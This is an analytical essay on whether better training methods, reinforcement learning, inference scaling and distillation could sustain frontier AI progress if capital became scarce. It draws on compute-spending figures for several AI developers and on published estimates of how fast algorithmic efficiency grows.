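# Can algorithmic efficiency and inference scaling replace scarce capital in AI progress?

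## What money buys in frontier AI, and what could replace it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nearly all are large language models, programs that learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Building them takes a great deal of computation, or compute, which runs on specialized chips in data centers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a running set of estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

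AI capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as chips, data centers and power equipment, is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Growth on that scale depends on continued funding from investors and lenders. In a capital tightening, AI developers and their suppliers could raise less money or would have to pay more for it. Progress might then slow sharply, or better methods might sustain much of it. Which is more likely depends first on what the money buys.

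### The life of a model

Researchers developing a new model first train small models to see which changes help, then test the promising changes at larger scales. They also generate synthetic training data and train some models that the company never releases. The training run that produces the released model comes last, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

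That final run has two main parts. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next throughout a very large body of text, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers when it predicts badly. This produces a base model, which developers judge by its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this is the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

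The company then runs the model for users, which is called inference. Inference costs grow with every question, unlike the costs of earlier stages. A developer pays for pretraining, for example, once per base model, however many people use it.

### What each stage costs

Developers rarely publish a breakdown of their spending, so the best figures come from leaks, stock market filings and estimates. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. Research and development (R&D) took about $5 billion and inference $1.8 billion. Epoch then estimated the cost of each model's final training run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, rented at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total, about a tenth of R&D spending. The cost of RL is harder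 to estimate separately. Outsiders knew so little about the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, that Epoch assumed their training took anywhere between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model.

Because one company's spending in one year may not be typical, Denain and Wu also looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final training probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often (failed jobs, debugging, waits between runs). Even so, all three companies used most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they released.

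For a few companies Epoch AI has also set compute beside the rest of the budget:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
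| Other | (under staff) | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections, but it fits later figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that, in its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic put these costs at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI, with around a billion users, has more usage to serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024.

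So a developer short of money could shift some of its budget to final training runs. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, tripling spending on those runs would cut the rest of the R&D budget by only about a fifth. But the developer would then run fewer of the experiments that produce better training methods.

How much training a given sum buys is simple arithmetic. Denain and Wu use this formula:

Cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

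Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, utilization is the share of that peak that does useful work, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. At 25% utilization, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second does about 9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations, the low end of Epoch's range for GPT-4o, would then need about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Doubling the utilization would halve that cost, as would a training method that reached the same result with half the operations, or a fall in the rental price to $1 an hour.

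### Owning chips, renting them, and who borrows

The credit market affects the price per chip-hour. A company that buys chips makes a capital expenditure, paying up front for hardware that will last several years, while a company that rents them has an operating expense, like wages or electricity. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips, which their AI labs share with the rest of the business. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026)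 reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

When a developer rents chips, the capital spending shifts to the chips' owner, who usually borrows to fund it. If lenders charge a higher rate, the owner will ask for a higher rent in the next contract or build less capacity. The developer then pays more for capacity or cannot get it at all.

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) analyzes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest backed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unbacked portion 8.5%, though some of that gap exists because the unbacked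 lenders are repaid last. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems fair for 2026, but Anthropic's revenue was growing extraordinarily fast, and a tightening might well begin with suppliers becoming less willing to offer such guarantees and lenders less willing to rely on them.

EconoTimes reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing capacity, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared infrastructure spending with revenue.

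Long contracts delay the effect on a developer, but they also make it harder to escape. Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised its cloud providers however little its customers use, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, and at that rate its cash would last more than three years even with no revenue. But its spending has grown quickly, from just $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

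### Effective compute

Researchers who want to compare money with method usually write the relation as

E = A × C

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a training method yields from a given amount of compute. E is effective compute. If A is 1 for some reference method and a new method needs half the operations for the same result, A for the new method is 2, and a developer using it trains as though it had twice the chips.

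C need not rise with every release. OpenAI used to raise training compute by around 100 times with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception, Epoch AI notes, and used less than GPT-4.5. Over longer stretches, though, C has climbed fast, and Epoch's trend figures give a rough idea of how much of the climb is money. Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiply the two and the result is close to the observed fivefold growth in compute. (The periods differ, so the match is looser than it looks.)

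If spending on training runs stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same rate, C would still rise by about half each year. If nothing else made up the difference, A would have to rise by an additional factor of 3.5 each year to keep E growing as fast as before. There is some dispute over measurements of how fast A has been rising. The formula also uses the same A for small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

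### Substitutes, complements and five candidates

Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each is worth more when used with the other. Tea is a substitute for coffee because people can drink it when coffee gets expensive, while milk is a complement because it is worth more to people who have coffee to put it in.

Algorithmic efficiency can be a substitute for compute or a complement to it. A developer that loses half its compute can restore its effective compute by doubling its algorithmic efficiency. But the same doubling adds far more effective compute for a developer with a million chips than for one with a thousand, so a better method can also be a reason to buy chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats researchers and compute as complements in the search for better methods, because researchers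 need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and the compute is useless unless researchers come up with experiments worth running.

Five things might replace capital. More efficient training reaches a given capability with fewer operations. RL adds skills to a base model whose pretraining the developer has already paid for. Inference scaling improves performance by using more computation when the model runs, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or many agents working on one problem. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, so the student's developer can skip much of the search. Better utilization gets more useful work out of chips that somebody has already bought.

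These substitutes for capital affect different parts of the cost. More efficient training raises A. Higher utilization gets more C out of the same chip-hours. Inference scaling is outside the formula because C counts only training compute. It also adds to the compute needed for serving, which already uses half of OpenAI's compute.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Much of the disagreement about these substitutes comes from two meanings of "progress": reaching a capability that no model had before (frontier progress) and reaching a known capability with fewer resources (catch-up progress). A small company that matches last year's best model for a fraction of the cost has made catch-up progress, which may be very impressive but doesn't show whether anyone could have reached that capability first on the same budget.

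Denain and Wu list several good reasons to expect followers to spend less than leaders. Ideas spread through publications and rumors; competitors can train on data that frontier models generate, or study a model's behavior to infer how it was built; and sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. A leader has to pay for failed experiments as well as successful ones. If this is right, we would expect followers to need less exploration and to use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs.

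The evidence for that prediction is thin. MiniMax's 22.6% fits it, but Z.ai's 12.3% is hardly above OpenAI's figure, and MiniMax's own share drops to about 12% without the training of its Hailuo video models (a lower bound, since the total still includes the research behind Hailuo). Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle much, as Denain and Wu say themselves. The difference in absolute spending is clearer. R&D compute cost OpenAI about $5 billion in 2024. Over roughly the following year, it cost Z.ai $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. But the two smaller companies were working behind the frontier, and their spending doesn't include whatever the leaders had spent on working out the methods first. If the leaders slowed down for lack of money, the followers could keep closing the gap for a time, but they would have less and less new work to copy.

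## Four positions on whether efficiency can stand in for capital

Whether and how much the leaders would slow down depends on how far better methods can replace money. Opinions fall into four rough groups. Some people think efficiency can substitute for compute. Others think it complements compute and loses much of its value when compute stops growing. A third group thinks efficiency mostly helps followers, and a fourth thinks a spending freeze would slow progress without stopping it.

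Most of the people who make these arguments were writing about regulation, export controls, or the chance that AI systems will speed up AI research, not about a shortage of capital. Applying their arguments to such a shortage takes extra reasoning, which is often the weakest part of the case.

### Efficiency as a substitute

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In recent years, better methods have done more to raise capability than larger training runs have.
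2. Methods would keep improving even if training runs stopped growing.
3. So a developer that could not afford larger runs could still push the frontier forward.

Two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, made a strong case for the first premise in December 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on their statements, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main driver of growth in capability, so total training compute had become a much worse guide than pretraining loss to what a model can do. McCandlish added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

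At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $220 million, a small fraction of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter. If frontier models cost that little to train, a developer could lose much of its funding and still afford the final run.

On the second premise, Kaplan argues that AI research is becoming more productive, so a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its internal research. RL partly explains this, because it can raise capability a great deal while the base model's loss barely changes. In a survey of the evidence on software progress, Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little.

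This is a good argument against the view that capability simply tracks the size of the training run, but it is less convincing as an argument that progress would survive a freeze on all spending. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A freeze would restrict those too. The second premise therefore needs a further claim, which Kaplan does not make, that researchers could keep finding better methods without more compute for their experiments.

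Kaplan had no reason to supply it, because the essay answers a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits tied partly to pretraining loss. Training compute entered the debate because laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models. McCandlish's word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations without making the statement false.

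### Efficiency as a complement

Anthropic has also argued the opposite. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". They multiply compute in the sense of E = A × C. They are a function of compute because researchers find them by running experiments, and more chips allow more experiments. Anthropic expects this feedback to strengthen as frontier models do more of the work of building their successors. A lead in compute would then produce a lead in methods.

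If capital tightened, the loop would run in reverse. A developer with less compute would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements, and each improvement would multiply a smaller stock of compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) at MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics and progress of computing, argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the efficiency gain from a method can depend on scale. They compare methods by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new one reaches it with C ÷ f(C), where f(C) is the gain. For some methods f is about the same at every scale, while for others, called scale-dependent improvements, it grows with C.

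Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only part of its network for each piece of text, might be 1.1 times as efficient as the ordinary design in a training run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

If most of the best methods behave like this, a developer limited to 10^20 operations would never get the fourfold gain. It might not discover such a method, because a 10% improvement in a small test is easy to overlook, and some methods that improve large models may make small ones worse.

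The historical record would also be misleading. As long as training runs grow several-fold a year, a single old invention delivers a larger gain each year. Efficiency measured against a fixed older method would therefore rise steadily even if nobody had invented anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from the MIT work that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A shortage of capital would presumably do the same.

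If they are right, the first premise of the substitute view is weaker, because some of the apparent gains from better methods come from more compute. But a freeze would not take away gains developers already have. In Davidson's example, a developer whose runs stay at 10^25 operations keeps the fourfold gain, though it stops growing. The developer can also still adopt any new method that helps at that scale. The MIT group also ran its experiments on very small models, so its conclusions about the frontier depend on a long extrapolation.

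Davidson accepts that scale-dependence would hold back progress on fixed compute, but thinks the effect is probably small. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs would not grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much.

Anthropic wrote in May that most performance gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also describes progress as "dominated by scale". Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years. Anthropic could consistently hold both views, because the two statements concern different periods and different uses of compute. The May paper looks back over more than a decade, and it covers experiments and the chips that serve customers, while Kaplan was discussing single training runs. Both statements could be true if modest final runs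 depend on an enormous budget for experiments.

But each statement also supports the argument it was made for. The May paper argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the December statements are meant to show that training compute has become a poor measure of capability.

### Efficiency as an advantage for followers

This view is easier to assemble from several writers than to find in one.

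1. Once one developer has reached a capability, others can match it with far less compute.
2. Much of that saving depends on the first developer having got there.
3. A developer aiming at a new capability has nobody to copy and must pay for the search.
4. So efficiency makes known capabilities cheap and leaves the frontier to those with capital.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports the first premise. It estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the best-known earlier estimate was about threefold. In a familiar example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with one of OpenAI's reasoning models within months, using less training compute.

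In a LessWrong comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one reader objected that the high figure comes mainly from including models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader says their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next efficient model to match them looked like a huge advance. Without those models, the estimate would probably fall back towards earlier estimates. The objection weakens the number but fits the wider view quite well, because the compute needed to match an inefficient leader can fall very fast while the most efficient methods improve much more slowly.

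Anthropic supports the second premise. It argues that Chinese developers, though short of chips, have stayed close to the frontier by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. The company grants that these developers are talented and inventive, but says their innovations have not made up for the lack of compute. It believes that closing both routes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. This prediction is fairly clear, but Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the policy.

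Gundlach and colleagues offer another reason to expect capital to keep its advantage. If efficiency gains grow with scale, the largest developers get the most from each new method, and small ones may progress not much faster than hardware improves. But this is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because if the best methods only help in large runs, small followers should find catching up harder than they apparently do. Perhaps their savings come mostly from distillation and better data, which a developer can use at modest scale.

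McCandlish's disclosure is also a problem for this view, because it concerns a leader that advanced the frontier with fairly small training runs, and efficiency clearly helped that leader. A defender could reply that the main expense of advancing the frontier is the experiments, which is plausible given how little of their R&D compute developers use for final runs. Even so, the claim that efficiency does nothing for leaders looks too strong.

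On this view, a tightening of capital would slow the leaders more than the followers. It might also lead to further tightening, since investors have less reason to fund an expensive model if a competitor can soon match it cheaply.

### A slowdown and not a stop

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a limit on compute growth that even a well-funded industry could reach. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. For a few years they can expand by taking capacity that other users would have had. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Quadrupling their compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI begins to accelerate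 economic growth dramatically.

Even if compute growth slows, Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall". Flat spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years, chips would improve, and companies could keep doing research and training new models with the compute they had.

By a rough calculation, the world's stock of AI chips could keep growing quickly even if spending on them stayed flat. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), so about 13 million were added that year. If annual spending had then stayed at its 2025 level while chip performance per dollar kept rising about 1.5 times a year, the same money would have bought about 20 million in 2026 and 30 million in 2027. The stock would have doubled in the first year and grown by 75% in the second. Growth would then have slowed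 towards 50% a year. Even if spending had fallen by half in 2026, the stock would have grown by about 50% that year. This calculation ignores chips that wear out and assumes that the rest of a data center gets cheaper as fast as the chips do.

However, Epoch is describing a plateau at the end of a boom, and a capital tightening could be rougher. Spending might fall for several years, and a developer that rents its chips could lose access to them even while the world's stock was growing. Somebody would probably run those chips as long as customers paid enough to cover electricity and staff, though perhaps not a frontier developer.

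This position is the hardest of the four to refute, partly because its holders claim the least. Epoch does not estimate how much slower progress would be, and it calls compute growth the key physical trend behind frontier progress, so someone could agree with the whole analysis and still expect a severe slowdown.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to seven questions that evidence could answer, at least in principle.

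1. How large are the efficiency gains? Suppose training compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and each doubling of effective compute brought about the same improvement. If efficiency grew threefold a year regardless, progress would continue at about 55% of its old pace. If it grew tenfold, the figure would be about 70%. Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold, so there is a lot left to learn. The source of the gains matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found in small-scale tests that better data contributed more than better models. Data can be expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on it.

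2. Do the gains need growing compute? The way to find out is to compare new methods with recent ones at several scales, including large ones. If the advantage is about the same at each scale, the complement view loses one of its main premises, though experiments would still cost money. AI companies probably have the best data on this, and Davidson urges them to publish it.

3. Can AI researchers replace experiments? Kaplan expects research productivity to keep rising, but the need for compute to test ideas, which Tadepalli stresses, applies to AI researchers as well as human ones. The useful evidence would be what a team discovers when it gets much more AI labor and no more chips. Epoch AI finds the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

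4. How far can RL and inference scaling take a fixed base model? Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes methods that stop helping beyond the largest amount of compute a model used per task in training from methods that keep helping past that point. A developer relying on methods that stop would have to pay for more training to go further. With methods that keep helping, it could buy new capability one task at a time, and only for the tasks worth the money.

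5. Can students outlive their teachers? A distilled model can be cheap and very good while stronger models are available to learn from. If the teachers stopped improving, its developer would need some other source of progress. Students that overtook their teachers without help from a newer one would count against the follower view.

6. How much slack do installed chips hold? Developers might get more useful work out of the chips they already use, or take over capacity that now serves other purposes. Either would delay the effects of a tightening, but both have a ceiling, and nobody can raise utilization above 100%.

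7. Are savings spent again? When AI gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises, which economists call a rebound effect. For a developer short of money, a lot depends on where the savings go. If they pay for more experiments, they help it find the next method. If they go into serving more users, they help only to the extent that those users bring in more than they cost.

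## How fast training efficiency improves

Researchers can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly. They look up or estimate the capability, training compute and release date of many models, and infer efficiency from those.

### Efficiency as what compute leaves unexplained

The usual method has four steps.

1. Choose a measure of capability, such as pretraining loss or scores on a set of benchmarks.
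2. Collect models whose training compute and release date are known, at least roughly.
3. Fit an equation such as capability = a + b × ln C + c × t, where C is training compute and t is the date in years. The fit gives b, the effect of more compute, and c, the effect of a later date.
4. Convert the effect of the date into compute. A year adds c to capability. To gain as much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply C by e^(c/b), and that factor is the yearly gain in efficiency.

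Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that models released a year later score 5 points higher with the same compute. On a logarithmic scale, 5 points corresponds to half of a tenfold increase in compute, so efficiency grew by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2, in that year.

In this equation, t stands for every change over time that C doesn't capture. These changes include better model designs, better data and reinforcement learning. They also include things that few people would call efficiency, such as test questions leaking into the training data or developers tuning their models to the tests. Economists have the same problem when they measure productivity, because they label the growth that their inputs can't explain as productivity growth.

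Training compute has also risen over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of release date. If every 2024 model had used exactly five times the compute of every 2023 model, no fit could tell the two effects apart. Researchers therefore depend on differences in compute among models released at about the same time, and those differences aren't random. In a 2025 note on selection bias in such estimates, Parker Whitfill points out that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, which outsiders can't see.

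The bias could make the efficiency estimate too low or too high. If developers with better methods also pay for larger runs, large models will do well partly because of those methods, but the fit will attribute the whole advantage to compute and understate efficiency. If they use their methods to save compute instead, the fit will overstate efficiency. Correcting for this would require data on methods that companies keep secret, or experiments that train old and new designs side by side.

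### Threefold a year, then sixfold

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pretraining. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The total for the period is usually given as about 22,000-fold. (A gain of exactly threefold a year would compound to about 177,000-fold over eleven years, while 22,000-fold works out at about 2.5-fold a year. "About three" covers a lot.)

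This estimate covers a period before developers put much effort into RL, and it is based on how well models predict text, which is only part of what users want from them.

A broader measure has to deal with the fact that benchmarks wear out. An early model scores zero on a hard mathematics test and a recent one gets nearly everything right on an easy test, so neither test can compare the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. They assume that

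expected score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100% and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place all of them on the scale, including pairs that never took a test in common.

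The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so its scores don't depend on assumptions about efficiency. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

On this scale, efficiency grew about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues say their estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

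The difference between the two papers' estimates doesn't show that progress doubled in speed, because the newer one uses later models and a different measure. Benchmark scores also reflect RL, which an estimate based on pretraining leaves out. GPT-5, for example, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and scored far higher, so this kind of fit counts the entire improvement as efficiency. But some of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which training compute doesn't include, so the sixfold figure may contain some inference scaling.

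The single scale also hides specialization. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer can therefore look more or less efficient depending on which tests the scale includes.

### Sixteenfold to sixtyfold, for followers

MIRI used a different method to estimate catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, MIRI identified every model that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it. It then drew a line through those models over time to measure how fast the compute fell.

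The median across those scores was 16-fold a year, so the compute needed to reach a known level halved about every three months. A weighted average gave 57-fold, or a halving every two months. The analyst chose the weights by judging how informative each score was.

Results for individual scores varied enormously. Three of the best-supported results, at 30, 35 and 40 points, were gains of 17-, 26- and 17-fold a year. The result at 45 points was about 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months of each other. It had nearly as much weight as any other result and accounts for much of the gap between the two headline figures. Leaving it out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The analyst also treated the headline figures with caution, and expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and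 200-fold.

The high figure does not depend mainly on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and the critic who had raised this objection accepted the analyst's evidence. When the analyst excluded both models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Gains were also large at scores from 30 to 40 points, where these models play no part.

Other parts of the criticism still hold. An estimate that ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold depending on the score chosen can't be very reliable. The data leave out many closed models because nobody outside the companies knows their training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case the later fall in compute was less steep than it looked. Developers are also more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks.

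The critic and the analyst ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up to an existing level of performance. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored about 66 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. The critic forecast that a year later, the model that reached that score with the least compute would need about 3 × 10^23 operations, a 13-fold reduction. The analyst also thought this quite likely.

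The three estimates answer different questions:

| Estimate | Models | Gain per year | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | How much less compute does it take to predict text equally well? |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | about 6-fold | How much less training compute does it take to reach the same general capability? |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | How fast does the least compute anyone has needed for a known capability fall? |

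(None of them concerns the price of using a model, which can fall for other reasons as well.)

The last of these is the easiest to observe but the least useful for predicting how frontier developers would fare if capital became scarcer, because followers' savings depend partly on the leaders' work.

A frontier developer would want to know how much further next year's methods would take the compute it already has. Nobody can observe this directly, because no one has trained models with older methods at today's scale. Researchers can train small models with the old methods at several sizes and extrapolate, but the result then depends mostly on the extrapolation. The sixfold estimate is probably the closest of the three to what such a developer needs, but it is still an average over many models, including those from developers behind the frontier.

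### Did the pace change in 2026?

The published estimates are all based on models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released figures for their pretraining loss, which has been falling faster at both companies.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI tested 13 base models on text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a version of pretraining loss, fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

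Loss can fall faster without efficiency improving faster, because a developer can also lower the loss by using more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for a faster fall: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of research at once, on much more compute than its earlier base models had used. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition.

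If this is right, the steep stretch and the flat one before it should be treated as one period. The decline since late 2022 then averages roughly 0.05 a year, about double the earlier rate and far less than seven times it. Compute would account for some of that doubling.

Anthropic's loss curve bends less sharply. According to 机器之心, the loss of its base models was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, and reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and about twice as fast afterwards, though comparing an internal model with released ones slightly overstates the recent rate. Anthropic and OpenAI test on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

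Two companies sped up in the same year, which makes explanations based on one company's troubles less satisfying, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from compute and how much from method. People close to the data suspect that method matters a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that improvements which arrived in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in effective compute. Neither remark is a measurement, and the companies would have to publish the compute behind each point on their curves to settle the question.

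### Frontier models under 10^26 operations

Anthropic has published a little about its compute. McCandlish stated that most of its 2026 models, some of them frontier models, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. He later clarified that this count includes RL and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN. So Anthropic did not stay below 10^26 by moving work from pretraining into RL.

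Nesov thinks the statement probably leaves out Opus 5.5 as well as Mythos and Fable, and that the models below the line are more likely to be Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Those models could have advanced the frontier when they were released, but stronger Claude models have followed. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the base model behind Mythos 5. If so, and if Anthropic counted only Opus 4.8's own training, the figure for Opus 4.8 leaves out the large cost of training that base model.

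Better methods and large runs can go together. In a hypothetical example from Nesov, Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and later methods are three times as efficient. A developer using them could match Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, but would need more to match Fable 5.2. Anthropic seems to want both better methods and larger runs. It has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks for safety work, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Nesov is an outsider guessing about a secretive company, and revised an earlier guess after the disclosure, cutting the estimated compute for training Opus 4.x from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000.

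Revisions like that one also affect the efficiency estimates, since researchers who fit capability to compute usually rely on outside estimates of compute. If those estimates are too high for recent models, the fit attributes some efficiency gains to compute. Suppose the estimates were right three years ago and are now three times too high. Then each year compute has grown by a factor of about 1.44 less than estimated, and efficiency has grown by the same factor more. A measured efficiency gain of sixfold a year would really be almost ninefold. An effect this large would require an error across the whole dataset, and Anthropic's disclosure covers only one company's models.

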